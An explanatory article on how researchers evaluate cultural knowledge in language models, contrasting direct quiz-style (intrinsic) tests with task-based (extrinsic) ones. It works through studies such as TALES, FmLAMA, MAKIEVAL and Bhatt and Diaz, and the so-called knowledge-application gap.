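# Extrinsic and intrinsic evaluation of cultural knowledge in language models

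## Testing stored knowledge and testing responses

Large language models pick up facts about food, weddings, holidays and manners from their training text. Researchers test this cultural knowledge in two ways. In intrinsic evaluation, they ask the model about it directly. In extrinsic evaluation, they give the model a task that a user might set, such as writing a story, and judge the knowledge by the response. Sometimes a model answers the direct question correctly but gets the same point wrong in the task. Researchers have several names for this shortfall, and the plainest is "knowledge-application gap".

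Families in Odisha, in eastern India, do not usually serve pakhala, a dish of fermented rice, at wedding feasts. In *TALES*, Bhagat, Bhatt and colleagues (2025) had language models write stories set in India and asked people from the places concerned to mark the mistakes. One story mentioned the smell of traditional Odia cooking, including pakhala, and an annotator objected that this was not wedding food. The team turned the objection into a quiz question that asked which of three dishes people do not usually serve at Odia wedding feasts: dalma (lentils with vegetables), pakhala or chhena poda (a baked cheese dessert).

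The story and the quiz question depend on the same fact. A model that picks pakhala in the quiz either has the fact in some form or guessed correctly. If the same model then writes a story in which pakhala is served at the wedding, training it on more text about Odisha may not fix the error.

### Where the distinction comes from

The terms intrinsic and extrinsic predate today's language models. Karen Sparck Jones and Julia Galliers set them out in their book *Evaluating Natural Language Processing Systems* (1995), when a typical system was a translator, a parser or a search engine. According to *Coherent Approaches to Evaluation*, a workshop report that quotes the book at length, intrinsic criteria concern a system's objective, and extrinsic criteria concern its function, meaning its role in the set-up of people and equipment around it. For a translation system, the quality of the translation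 is an intrinsic criterion, and how easily a human editor can fix the output is an extrinsic one.

Whether a measure is intrinsic or extrinsic depends on where the evaluator draws the boundary of the system. If the system is a whole translation office, including its editors, then the speed of producing a finished text becomes an intrinsic measure, and the extrinsic question is whether the text is useful to, say, a scientist scanning foreign literature. *Towards Better NLP System Evaluation* (Sparck Jones, 1994) also includes a warning about generic systems, meaning those not built for a particular task. Sparck Jones wrote that intrinsic tests of these systems are "of limited value" and that evaluators need to try them in a variety of environments. This warning applies to present-day language models, which are extremely generic.

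Even an extrinsic test can differ from real use. Resnik and Lin (2010) describe a language analyser that researchers judge by how much it improves a search engine, a test that still leaves out the person searching. Asking an annotator to read a story for mistakes has a similar weakness, since the annotator never wanted the story.

The distinction between knowing and doing comes from a different field, the study of how people get along across cultures. *The Identification and Assessment of Intercultural Competence as a Student Outcome* (Deardorff, 2004) reports a study that questioned a panel of intercultural experts in three rounds, refining their definitions each time, and then checked the results with university administrators. At least 80% of both groups accepted 44 elements of competence. Deardorff arranged these in a pyramid, which *Intercultural Competence Model* (Deardorff, 2006) also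 presents. The base consists of the attitudes of respect, openness and curiosity, and knowledge and skills sit side by side above it. The next level is an "internal outcome", a shift in one's frame of reference that brings adaptability and empathy. At the top is an "external outcome", effective and appropriate behaviour. Behaviour is effective if it achieves valued objectives, and appropriate if it does so without breaking valued rules.

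Two of Deardorff's findings apply fairly directly to machines. First, she remarks that "knowledge does not guarantee intercultural competence", and the experts and administrators in her study could not agree on whether assessments should include knowledge tests. Second, in a 2014 essay she counted more than 140 instruments for measuring competence and found that most rely on self-report. Self-report captures half of competence at best, because only other people can judge whether behaviour was appropriate.

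Bhatt and Diaz (2024), in *Extrinsic Evaluation of Cultural Competence in Large Language Models*, brought the two traditions together. They called the existing tests of cultural facts and values intrinsic, since those tests don't involve any application, and matched them to the knowledge part of competence. Extrinsic tests would cover the skill of communicating with people from a culture. Bhatt and Diaz use Deardorff's term "skills" a little loosely. Her skills are ways of acquiring and processing knowledge, such as listening, observing and interpreting, while what they call skill is closer to her external outcome.

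Later papers divide competence in other ways. *SocialCC* (Wu, Lian and colleagues, 2025) scores awareness, knowledge and behaviour separately in simulated conversations. *Defining Cultural Capabilities for AI Evaluation* (Nejadgholi, Kianpour and colleagues, 2026) starts from three models of human competence, including Deardorff's, and keeps only what can show up in text, leaving out motives and feelings. Of its three levels, awareness is having accurate information, sensitivity is framing it respectfully, and competence is adapting as a conversation goes on. In its example, a user from Japan wants help apologising to an older colleague. A model might give correct facts about Japanese workplaces but present them as a rule for every office and generation, or fail to adjust when the user explains more.

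They observe that most benchmarks test only facts. They also complain that researchers swap the terms so freely that construct validity suffers, meaning the degree to which a test measures the quality it is named for. The use of "awareness" supports this complaint, since Nejadgholi and colleagues use it to mean having the facts, while Wu and colleagues use it to mean noticing a cultural conflict in the middle of a conversation. Their own scheme is also hard to apply to the pakhala story. The story may be respectful, and it has no second turn to adapt to, so the mistake would have to count against awareness, even for a model that answers the quiz question correctly.

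### Asking for the fact

One intrinsic method is the fill-in-the-blank sentence. Zhou, Karidi and colleagues (2024), in *Does Mapo Tofu Contain Coffee?*, built a dataset called FmLAMA from Wikidata, a public database of facts. It holds 33,600 dishes from 128 countries with their listed ingredients. The researchers put the name of a dish into a template such as "X is a dish made with Y" and leave the ingredient blank. They do not wait for the model to write something. They take every ingredient in the set as a candidate, compute the probability that the model assigns to it in the blank, and rank the candidates. Each dish then gets an average precision:

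$$AP = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{k} P@k \times rel@k$$

Here $R$ is the set of listed ingredients, $P@k$ is the share of the top $k$ candidates that are on the list, and $rel@k$ is 1 if the candidate at rank $k$ is on the list and 0 otherwise. If a dish has two listed ingredients and the model ranks them first and fourth, the score is (1/1 + 2/4) / 2, or 0.75.

The models were BERT, T5, multilingual versions of both, Qwen2, Llama 2 and Llama 3, all well behind current models. They favoured food knowledge common in the United States. Stating the country explicitly ("In China, X is a dish made with Y") improved the results considerably, so wording matters even when a question asks only for a fact. The researchers also included a baseline that named the ten most common ingredients, whatever the dish. It scored 18 out of 100 on Italian dishes, compared with 8 for BERT and about 30 for Llama 3. A good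 part of what looks like knowledge of Italian cooking can therefore be matched by always naming common ingredients such as salt and flour.

The sparse answer key also makes exact matching unreliable. Wikidata lists about two ingredients per dish on average, and only "cheese" for the Italian dish frico, so a model that ranks mozzarella first gets no credit. Zhou and colleagues hired people familiar with each cuisine to accept substitutes and traditional ingredients missing from the list.

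Multiple choice avoids the problem of the incomplete key by fixing the options in advance, as in the pakhala question. But guessing raises scores, so a model with no information about Odia weddings still gets that question right one time in three. A model that has half the facts in a three-option test and guesses the rest will score about 67%.

A different sort of test uses value surveys, which social scientists wrote for people. In the survey used to score countries on Geert Hofstede's six cultural dimensions, respondents rate how important it would be, in an ideal job, to have enough time for their personal or home life. In the World Values Survey, whose latest wave drew more than 129,000 respondents in 64 countries between 2017 and 2022, people say whether they agree that "when a mother works for pay, the children suffer". Researchers put such questions to a model, sometimes telling it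 to answer as a person from a given country, and compare its answers with those of real respondents.

Questions about values don't have a single correct answer, as the question answered by "pakhala" does. The target is a distribution of opinion, and in many countries opinion is split. Wu and colleagues dealt with this by keeping only 24 questions from the World Values Survey, and for each question only the countries where more than 80% of respondents agreed with the statement. This makes scoring possible but leaves out every value on which a country is divided.

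All these methods depend on the model's outputs or the probabilities it assigns. Researchers can also train a simple classifier, called a linear probe, on the model's internal activations to see what information can be read from them.

### Scoring a response

A story has no answer key, and scoring methods differ mainly in how much of the story they take into account. The simplest methods compare words. Bhatt and Diaz used word edit distance, the number of words inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one text into another, divided by the length of the longer text. "He kicked the soccer ball" becomes "He kicked the football" in two steps, which gives 2/5, or 0.4. They also used BLEU, a measure from machine translation that counts shared sequences of words, and TF-IDF, which gives a high weight to words that are frequent in the responses for one country and rare in the rest. These measures show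 whether a model varies its text when the country changes, and with what vocabulary, but not whether the variation is right. For example, a wedding story that mentions pakhala many times would look very Odia by TF-IDF, even if the dish was out of place at a wedding.

Entity matching goes a step further by identifying the things that words refer to. In *MAKIEVAL*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked seven models for short texts about, for example, a person from the United States reading a favourite book. They collected 500 responses for every combination of 13 languages, 19 countries and regions, and six topics. GPT-4o-mini then extracted the book titles, dishes or garments, and a program linked each to its Wikidata entry. The program checked each entry's broader categories to avoid confusing lemon the fruit with *Lemon* the film. Because an entry has the same identifier in every language,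 the German and English titles of *To Kill a Mockingbird* count as one book.

The paper uses four measures. Granularity is how specific an entity is, so a particular dish scores higher than "vegetables". Diversity is the number of different entities. Culture specificity is the share of entities that belong to the country in the prompt, and culture consensus is the overlap between the entities in two languages. In the paper's example, three responses in English mention *To Kill a Mockingbird* twice and *The Great Gatsby* once, so diversity is 2 and specificity is 1. Three responses in German mention *To Kill a Mockingbird*, *The Old Man and the Sea* and *The Hobbit*, so diversity is 3. Specificity is two thirds because Tolkien, who wrote *The Hobbit*, was not American.

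Zhao and colleagues found that the models, including GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B, all scored higher when prompted in English. They conclude that English does more to activate cultural knowledge. They may well be right, but an extraction model or database that handles English better would also raise the English scores. The method also has the same weakness as word counts, because pakhala really is Odia and its appearance at the wedding would therefore raise the specificity score.

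A reader from Odisha catches the mistake and can explain it. In the study by Bhagat and colleagues, annotators highlighted the faulty passage, categorized it and wrote a comment, and the quiz question came from this process. Human annotation is the closest equivalent to Deardorff's requirement that others judge what is appropriate. It is also slow and expensive, so researchers increasingly use an LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's responses. In *ExCAM*, Leiter, Song and colleagues (2026) present what they believe is the first dedicated metric that finds, rates and explains cultural errors in free text.

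It is unclear how far such judges can be trusted. *LLMs as Cultural Archives* (2026) compared GPT-4o's scores for culturally themed stories with human ratings. Correlations were between 0.7 and 0.9 for stories in Indonesian, Chinese and Modern Standard Arabic. For stories in English they were moderate or worse, including zero for the coherence of the Indonesian stories and −0.6 for the fluency of the Egyptian ones. GPT-4o did well where the human raters agreed, so the ratings may explain some of the low correlations. Using a model as a judge can also be circular. A judge that lacks the fact about pakhala will pass the story, and one that has the fact may still fail to use it, since grading is itself a task. Giving the judge the relevant fact along with the response removes some of this risk.

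### Three differences that "extrinsic" can hide

Unlike the multiple-choice question, the story requires the model to produce text instead of selecting an option, and to use the fact for another purpose without being asked for it. In many real tasks, the user does not name the culture either, so the model must infer it from an implicit cue, such as the language of the request or the name of a local shop. Authors have used "extrinsic" for tests that differ from a quiz in one, two or all three of these respects. The invented prompts below all involve the same fact and show how these differences can occur separately.

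| Prompt | Answer | The fact | The culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of these do Odia families not serve at a wedding: dalma, pakhala or chhena poda? | selected | asked for | named |
| Which rice dish do Odia families leave off the wedding menu? | produced | asked for | named |
| Which of these three menus suits an Odia wedding? | selected | needed | named |
| Write a story about an Odia wedding feast. | produced | needed | named |
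| Plan the food for my sister's wedding in Cuttack. | produced | needed | inferred |

An open-ended quiz question differs from a multiple-choice one only in the form of the answer. The tester still asks for the fact and names the culture. If a model scores lower on open questions, the cause may be that recall is harder than recognition, or just that the model can no longer pick the right option by luck. Neither would be much evidence of what the model would do with the fact in a story. But open questions resemble open-ended generation, in which a model writes free text without answer options, so it is easy to misreport the drop as a failure to apply knowledge.

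A benchmark can also keep a fact the same and vary how much a question requires the model to apply it. *KLEAR* (2026), published in November, does this by rewriting Korean questions at rising levels of application. None of the eight models it tested did better at the top level than at the one below. When the prompt supplied the relevant knowledge, seven of the eight models scored between 83% and 100% at the middle level. At the top level, accuracy stayed between 63% and 94%, and it rose by another 3 to 15 points when the prompt also contained statements about how to apply the knowledge. Missing knowledge is therefore unlikely to explain the top-level errors that remained after the prompt supplied the facts.

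A model that plans a bad menu for a wedding in Cuttack may know about Odia weddings but not recognize that the city is in Odisha. *A Unified Framework to Quantify Cultural Intelligence of AI* (2026) treats detecting the cultural context as a separate capability from responding well within it. Zhao and colleagues vary how much the model must infer by using prompts that name a country ("a person from Spain"), hint at it with a common first name ("Juan"), or leave it out. However, *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (2026) reports that recent models usually work out where the user is from but don't use this information unless the prompt guides them to.

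### Why the two tests need the same facts

For any one fact, a direct question and a task together allow four outcomes.

| | Applies the fact in the task | Does not apply it |
|---|---|---|
| **Knows it** (answers the direct question correctly) | Knowledge in use | Knowledge-application gap |
| **Does not know it** | Right by luck or by avoidance | Missing knowledge |

The case in the bottom left cell can arise because a model that knows nothing about Odia weddings can still write that "the guests ate well" without making a mistake. Whoever designs the test must decide whether that counts as applying the fact, and a lenient rule will reward bland stories.

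The cells need different remedies. Missing knowledge requires more data or a way for the model to look things up, while a gap requires better use of what the model already knows. It therefore matters how many facts fall into each cell, and two average scores cannot show this. Suppose that models A and B are each tested on ten facts about Odisha, once in a quiz and once in tasks, and each gets six right in both. Model A succeeds on the same six facts both times, so it lacks four facts but has no gap. Model B has the same average scores but applies only two of the six facts it knows, which leaves a gap on four. It gets the four tasks involving facts it does not know right by luck or by writing around the difficulty.

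More generally, if a model knows a share $k$ of the facts and applies a share $a$, the share in the gap cell can lie anywhere from $\max(0, k-a)$ to $\min(k, 1-a)$. With 60% on both tests, the range is 0 to 40%. With 80% in the quiz and 50% in the tasks, it is 30% to 50%. Subtracting one average from the other gives only the lower end of the range. Combining the two scores does no better. *AdaCultureSafe* (2026) merges a knowledge score and a score for respectful responses into one F-score, and models A and B would tie on it. The paper also reports a rank correlation between the two scores, which is more informative here because it reflects whether they rise and fall together.

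Even these limits hold only if the quiz and the tasks cover the same facts. If the quiz is about food and the tasks are about funerals, a lower score on the tasks may mean only that funerals are harder. Zhou and colleagues avoid a similar problem by not comparing scores between subsets of their food data, because a larger subset has more candidate ingredients and is therefore harder. The solution is to pair each knowledge question with a task that depends on the same cultural fact, and to fill in the table fact by fact. *The "Knowledge-Behavior Gap" in Cultural Taboo Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) does this for taboos, sorting each one by whether the model recognises it and whether the model acts on it.

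Matching does not remove measurement error. If a model knows and applies all of 100 facts, and two tests each mark one answer in ten wrong by accident, about nine facts will land in the gap cell although no gap exists. About nine more will land in the opposite cell, as facts the model applied without knowing them. This second count is useful when a study reports a gap, because if both tests err about equally often and the gap cell is much fuller than its opposite, accident is a poor explanation for the gap.

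## Stories and explanations for 193 nationalities

Bhatt and Diaz (2024) collected about four million responses from six models to see what changed when the prompt named a different nationality. They did not pair quiz questions with tasks. They concluded that intrinsic and extrinsic measures of cultural competence do not correlate, which is a stronger claim than their data support.

The study used two prompts, each with 193 nationalities. The story prompt was "Write a children's story about {topic} for a/an {nationality} kid in English", with 35 topics such as honesty, farm animals and school. The explanation prompt was "Explain {topic} to a/an {nationality} person in English", with 345 topics in 13 categories, from inertia and photosynthesis to elections. Both prompts included "in English" because GPT-3.5 Turbo otherwise often answered in the country's main language, such as Spanish for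 a Mexican.

The other models were Gemma 2B and 7B, Llama 2 7B and 13B, and Llama 3 8B. All six are now obsolete, so the results are mainly of historical interest. Each model gave five responses to every prompt. Explanations stopped at 100 tokens, roughly 75 words, which left little room to explain what an election is and then describe how a particular country runs one.

### Variation and vocabulary

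The first question was whether the responses changed at all with the nationality. For each topic, Bhatt and Diaz calculated a lexical variance from the word edit distance (WED) between responses:

$$\frac{1}{|N|^2}\sum_{n \in N}\sum_{n' \in N}\frac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{WED}(O_n, O_{n'})^2$$

Here $N$ is the set of nationalities and $O_n$ is the response for nationality $n$. Suppose there are three nationalities, and the distances between their stories are 0.4, 0.6 and 0.6. The squared distances add up to 0.88, and dividing by 9 gives a variance of about 0.098.

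A model with some randomness in its settings writes a different story each time it gets the same prompt, so Bhatt and Diaz also measured the variance among the five responses for each nationality as a control. Variance across nationalities was higher than variance within them for every model and both tasks. Stories varied more than explanations. How much the explanations varied depended more on the topic, probably because some topics, such as elections, differ by country and others, such as inertia, don't.

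The size of this difference is uncertain. The formula includes each response's distance from itself, which is always zero. These pairs have little effect with 193 responses, but with five responses they make up 5 of the 25 pairs. If Bhatt and Diaz used the same formula for the control, the variance within nationalities is about a fifth too low, and some of the difference is an artefact of the formula.

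The word lists are better evidence that the models responded to the nationality. Bhatt and Diaz combined each country's responses into one document and used TF-IDF to find the most distinctive words in each. In GPT-3.5's explanations of politics, the Indian list included "lok", "rajya" and "sabha", from the names of the two houses of parliament, and "bjp", the governing party. The German list had "bundestag", the British one "brexit" and the American one "gun". The stories differed mainly in names, such as Raj and Priya for India, Amir for Afghanistan and Oliver for Britain.

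Other lists were less impressive. The Chinese politics list contained "royalty", "channels" and "capable" but no Chinese institution. Science topics produced few words with an obvious link to a country. The top words for Nigerian stories included "simba" and "zuri", which are Swahili, a language of East Africa. The Afghan politics list included "wolesi jirga", the lower house of a parliament that stopped sitting when the Taliban took power in 2021. TF-IDF cannot show whether the explanations mentioned this, and Bhatt and Diaz acknowledge that they did not check whether the adaptations were correct.

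Both authors returned to the story prompt two years later. In *Characterizing Cultural Localization in AI-Generated Stories*, Bhatt, Vijay and colleagues (2026) examined whether the stories differed in anything besides such words. They used 125 topics, the same 193 nationalities and five models, including GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B. They trained a classifier to guess the nationality from the story. It was nearly perfect on GPT-4o mini's stories, with an F1 score of 0.968, compared with 0.005 for random guessing. They then hid the words most strongly associated with each nationality. Hiding 11% of the vocabulary reduced the classifier to chance on these stories, and the other models' stories required between 9% and 17%.

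The remaining text had a lot in common across nationalities. The phrase "there lived a young boy named" appeared for all 193, followed by a name such as Timmy, Liwei or Arjun. For 58 nationalities, a child loved to play something, such as baseball in America, cricket in India or hockey in Canada. Some South Korean stories had a school named Hanbok, after the traditional dress.

This experiment does not quite show that only the vocabulary varied. The researchers trained the classifier on complete stories, where names alone give the answer, so it could succeed without learning subtler signs such as plot. A classifier trained on the masked stories might have done better than chance, since masked stories for the same nationality were still a little more alike than those for different ones. However, *AI-generated stories favour stability over change* (Rettberg and Wigers, 2025) found little variation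 in plot across 11,800 stories generated with GPT-4o mini, 50 for each of 236 countries. National symbols varied, but the stories were overwhelmingly about someone who lives in or returns to a small town and settles a minor conflict by reviving a tradition and organising a community event.

### Comparing stories with surveys

Bhatt and Diaz also asked whether countries with similar values got similar responses. This question linked their study to intrinsic evaluation, which often relies on value surveys. They represented each country by its scores on Hofstede's six dimensions (94 countries) or by its answers to 249 questions from the World Values Survey (64 countries). They measured the difference in two countries' values by the distance between their scores, and the similarity of two responses with BLEU.

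The comparison uses one country at a time as an anchor and ranks the others twice, once by how similar their stories are to the anchor's and once by how close their values are. This example uses invented figures, with India as the anchor.

| Country | Similarity to the Indian story | Rank | Distance from Indian values | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nepal | 0.40 | 1 | 25 | 2 |
| Kenya | 0.35 | 2 | 20 | 1 |
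| Brazil | 0.30 | 3 | 60 | 4 |
| Norway | 0.20 | 4 | 45 | 3 |

Kendall's rank correlation counts the pairs of countries that the two rankings put in the same order. Four countries make six pairs. The rankings disagree about Nepal and Kenya and about Brazil and Norway, and they agree about the other four pairs. With no ties, the correlation is the number of agreements minus the number of disagreements, divided by the number of pairs:

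$$\tau = \frac{4 - 2}{6} \approx 0.33$$

A value of 1 means the rankings are identical, −1 means one is the reverse of the other, and 0 means they agree on half of the pairs. Bhatt and Diaz repeated this with every country as the anchor and averaged the results for each topic.

The correlations were close to zero, mostly slightly positive with Hofstede's dimensions and mostly slightly negative with the World Values Survey. A correlation of 0.05 would mean that the rankings agree on 52.5% of pairs, barely above the 50% expected by chance. There was no clear trend by model or task. For GPT-3.5's stories, the correlation was positive for Russia, China, Japan and Australia and negative for the United States, Canada and India. This does not fit the usual pattern of models doing worse on non-Western countries.

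The sign changed even though the responses were the same in both comparisons and only the survey and the set of countries differed. This is a reason for caution about the method, because whether a model appears to follow cultural values or go against them may depend at least partly on the choice of survey.

### What a weak correlation can mean

Bhatt and Diaz concluded from these results that intrinsic and extrinsic measures are not correlated. But the surveys record people's answers, and Bhatt and Diaz did not give the six models the survey questions or any other test of knowledge. A model would have been compared with the same ranking of countries whether it could predict every country's answers or none of them. The study therefore cannot place a model in a row of the table of four outcomes in the previous section, or separate missing knowledge from a knowledge-application gap.

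Even a culturally competent writer would probably not produce a high correlation. "Tommy" and "Lily" were among the most distinctive words for both American and British stories. These names make the stories more similar, but the similarity comes from a shared language, not necessarily from shared values. Two countries with nearly identical values could still give their children entirely different names. A good explanation of inertia should be much the same everywhere, so the ranking would reflect little except noise.

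*Toward Socially Aware Vision-Language Models* (Mukherjee and Ghosh, 2025) provides a rough check by repeating the story task with five models that take pictures as well as text, pairing each prompt with a matching image. The models generated 73,500 stories covering 42 countries. Again the stories varied more across nationalities than within them, and the correlations with survey values were close to zero. Two annotators and Claude Sonnet 4 also rated 50 stories per model.

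The ratings and the correlations ranked the models differently. Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 3 4B received the highest ratings for cultural authenticity, 6.28 and 5.78 out of 10, but both had negative correlations with Hofstede's dimensions. Qwen 2.5 VL 7B had the best correlation but an authenticity rating of only 4.28. This evidence is weak, because there were only five models and two human raters, who can't have known all 42 countries first-hand, but it doesn't support the idea that a higher rank correlation means a better story.

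Bhatt and Diaz also make a more modest claim, that a model could reproduce every country's survey answers and still lack cultural competence in a real task. This is plausible, but their experiment did not test it. Later studies with matched items provide relevant evidence.

### The parallel with bias

To support their conclusion, Bhatt and Diaz cite research on social bias, where intrinsic and extrinsic measures often disagree. The best-developed example is by Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020). *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* examines word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers so that words used in similar ways lie close together. The intrinsic measure was the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which compares, for example, how close male and female words lie to words about careers and words about family.

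For the extrinsic measure, they built the embeddings into systems and checked whether the systems did worse for one group than another. One system worked out which person a pronoun refers to. In "The nurse treated the farmer because she was screaming", a biased system may fail to connect "she" with the farmer. Others detected hate speech in English and Spanish. The team then made the embeddings more or less biased, either by resampling the training text or by moving the word vectors afterwards, and took both measurements again. They did this across hundreds of trained models to see whether the two measurements rose and fell together.

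The intrinsic and extrinsic measures mostly did not rise and fall together. The clearest exception was the pronoun task with word2vec embeddings, where the correlation was moderate and positive. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues had expected this task to show the strongest link, because it and WEAT both use common career words. With fastText embeddings, even this correlation disappeared.

Later work suggests that mismatched tests caused part of the disagreement. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis with a WEAT built from the words in the extrinsic tests. The correlation became moderate to high for the pronoun task but stayed near zero for hate speech. In *Choose Your Lenses* (2022), an intrinsic measure correlated strongly with extrinsic ones when both came from the same dataset, but the correlation disappeared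 when the intrinsic measure came from a different dataset. The choice of intrinsic measure also matters, even with a single extrinsic test. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021) tested five language models and found that some intrinsic measures correlated strongly with bias in the task and others much less.

The parallel is useful mainly as a lesson in method. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues took intrinsic and extrinsic measurements on the same embeddings, a comparison Bhatt and Diaz did not make. Follow-up studies showed that the relationship between the two measurements depends heavily on whether the tests match in content.

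The parallel is weaker as evidence about cultural knowledge. WEAT measures distances between words in a component that engineers then build into a separately trained system. When a language model answers a quiz and writes a story, the same model does both, so the results might be more closely related. Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024) studied a closer case in *Bias in Language Models*. They gave seven language models three standard tests of gender bias about occupations and three realistic tasks: writing bedtime stories, user personas and English exercises. They found no correspondence between the results of the tests and the tasks. But with only seven models, a correlation has to reach about 0.75 to be statistically significant, so they could easily have missed a moderate one. A bias score also describes a general tendency, whereas a model can get a cultural fact right or wrong in a particular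 sentence.

### Writing with a model's suggestions

Bhatt and Diaz called for studies of how cultural adaptation affects users and whether they want it. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) partly answer this call in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*. They asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write four short texts in English: one each about a favourite food, public figure, and festival or holiday, and an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. As they typed, 36 of the Indians and 29 of the Americans, chosen at random, received suggestions from GPT-4o of up to ten words at a time, which they could accept with the tab key or ignore.

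The Indian participants accepted 25% of the suggestions in an average task and the Americans 19%. Accepted suggestions made up 53% of the Indians' text and 42% of the Americans'. The Indians finished 35% faster and the Americans 30% faster. But the Indians gained less speed from each suggestion they accepted, and they changed suggestions in slightly more of their texts.

Agarwal and colleagues tested whether the writing converged by embedding each text and comparing Indian with American texts on the same topic. Average similarity was 0.48 without suggestions and 0.54 with them. They also trained a classifier to tell the two nationalities apart, and its accuracy fell from 90.6% without suggestions to 83.5% with them. For the emails alone, it fell from 82.9% to 60%. Always guessing the larger group would have scored about 55%. The emails contained no dishes or festivals that could reveal the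 writer's nationality, so this drop suggests that the style had changed as well as the subject matter.

Average similarity between embeddings can mislead. In *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, Liu and Shu (2026) cut the same online comments to different lengths and found that the longer versions scored as more similar with two of three embedding models, although the content had not changed. Length probably doesn't explain the result here, since the texts in all four groups were similar in length.

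A more serious difficulty is that texts taken half from GPT-4o will resemble each other whoever writes them. Similarity also rose among the Indians and among the Americans, though by less. To find the direction of the change, Agarwal and colleagues compared writers who had suggestions with writers from the other country who had none. Suggestions moved the Indians' writing toward the Americans' unaided style (an effect size of 0.22) more than they moved the Americans' writing toward the Indians' (0.12). This is consistent with a model that favors Western styles, but the Indians also used more of the suggested text, which could also explain the larger shift. Agarwal and colleagues regard this heavier use as part of the cultural effect and did not try to control for it.

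The model's first suggestion for a food was always pizza or sushi, and its first suggestion for a festival was always Christmas. Sushi appeared in three Indian essays written with suggestions and in none written without them. The share of Indians who chose Christmas barely changed, from 3 of 24 without suggestions to 5 of 36 with them. The descriptions changed more than the choices. One participant writing about Diwali without suggestions mentioned the worship of the goddess Laxmi and of cows. Another, writing with suggestions, mentioned lamps and fireworks but not worship, and described family gatherings, gifts and "happiness and warmth".

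Ignorance probably does not explain these suggestions, since GPT-4o switched to Indian ones in a preliminary check when the text already typed gave an Indian context. But Agarwal and colleagues did not test its knowledge of Diwali, so the missing worship is at most a probable case of the knowledge-application gap.

A newer experiment separates the effect of a cultural mismatch from the effect of using a Western model. In *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email*, Sakai, Shoda and colleagues (2026) had 86 Japanese and 89 American employees write emails to a supervisor in their own language. Each wrote one email without a draft, one with a direct draft and one with an indirect, apologetic draft. Models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 generated the drafts. Without a draft, the Japanese employees apologized more and used more polite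 softening than the Americans. With a draft, both groups moved toward its style, and they moved furthest when that style was foreign to them.

Some of that difference is unavoidable, because a direct writer's style is further from an apologetic draft than from a direct one. Sakai and colleagues also picked the drafts with the greatest contrast, so everyday drafts would probably have smaller effects. Still, the Americans' writing shifted most with the apologetic drafts, so a draft does not have to pull a writer's style toward the West.

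## Stories set in India, and quiz questions made from their errors

Bhatt and Diaz compared stories with surveys of people, so they could not tell whether a model already had the facts that its stories got wrong. Bhagat and colleagues, whose study produced the pakhala question, turned readers' objections to stories into quiz questions for the same models. The models answered about 77% of the English questions correctly, and the team concluded that a lack of knowledge cannot explain most of the mistakes. The results suggest that the models had many of the facts in some form, but do not establish that they were worse at using those facts in a story than at answering questions about them.

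### Seven kinds of misrepresentation

The team began with 24 people at an academic institution in India, most of them in their twenties. Each read at least three English stories that GPT-4 had written about festivals, weddings, childhood or daily life in the reader's own region. Nine discussed the stories in three groups, and the other 15 marked them up alone. Three researchers labelled the comments independently, and the team merged the 18 resulting labels into seven categories.

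| Category | In the story | The objection |
|---|---|---|
| Cultural inaccuracy | A wedding guest wears a mundavalya | Only the bride and groom wear this ornament |
| Unlikely scenario | Decorations fill the streets of Pune for one wedding | Nobody is that rich |
| Cliché | Every South Indian household drinks filter coffee | Many people prefer tea |
| Oversimplification | A Kolkata wedding has "rangoli" floor art | The local art has its own name, alpana |
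| Factual error | The desert begins at the edge of Jodhpur | There is no desert there |
| Linguistic inaccuracy | A character calls her aunt "phuphaji" | The word means an uncle |
| Logical error | Maya meets the priest, Father Thomas, at a temple | He would be at a church |

These categories mix mistakes with matters of taste. The reader who objected to the filter coffee agreed that people in South India drink coffee, but called the detail a stereotype. In the guidelines for the larger study that followed, the team described clichés, unlikely scenarios and oversimplifications as "not necessarily errors". Some categories also have more to do with knowledge than others. Getting the mundavalya right requires knowledge of Maharashtrian weddings, but GPT-4 surely had enough information to place a Father Thomas in a church.

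### What readers marked in 540 stories

For the larger study, six models wrote stories of about 1,000 words: GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 32B and Aya 32B, a model designed to be multilingual. All six came out in 2024 or the first half of 2025 and are well behind current models. Every prompt named a place. One asked for a story about a visit to a local market, another about a wedding, and another about a young person torn between a traditional value and a personal wish.

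The study used 108 annotators from 71 cities, towns and villages, hired through AI4Bharat, a language technology lab at IIT Madras. Each annotator read five stories, written by five different models, about a place they knew well. The stories were in a mix of English and the annotator's own language, and the study covered 13 Indic languages. The annotators made 2,925 annotations, an average of 5.42 per story, and marked something in 88% of the stories.

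The 88% is easy to misread because it includes stories whose only problem was a spelling mistake or a cliché. The guidelines asked for "any and all comments" about things that stood out. The study also had no human-written stories for comparison, and an author from Delhi who set a story in a small town in Manipur would probably get some complaints too.

Only one person read each story, so it is unknown how often a second reader would have agreed. Agreement varied widely in *Toward Cultural Alignment* (Ochieng, Ali and colleagues, 2026), in which 19 people from five African communities rated illustrated stories about everyday life with diabetes. Several readers from the same community rated each story. On a measure where 1 means perfect agreement, agreement on overall scores was 0.81 for Hausa stories and about 0.6 for Kikuyu, Luo and Xhosa ones. It was only 0.33 for Xichangana stories, from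 Mozambique, partly because the readers gave nearly all of them low scores.

A single reader can also miss errors. *JuICE* (2026) used a stricter procedure on 1,050 stories, lists of ideas and pieces of advice that newer models (GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B) wrote for the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh. Two native speakers annotated each response, and an error counted only if every human who checked it agreed. The annotators found an average of 2.26 errors per response on their own. They also accepted many errors that two language models had proposed and they had not marked themselves, which brought the total to 7,470, or about seven per response. The count of 5.42 for the Indian stories could therefore be too low as easily as too high.

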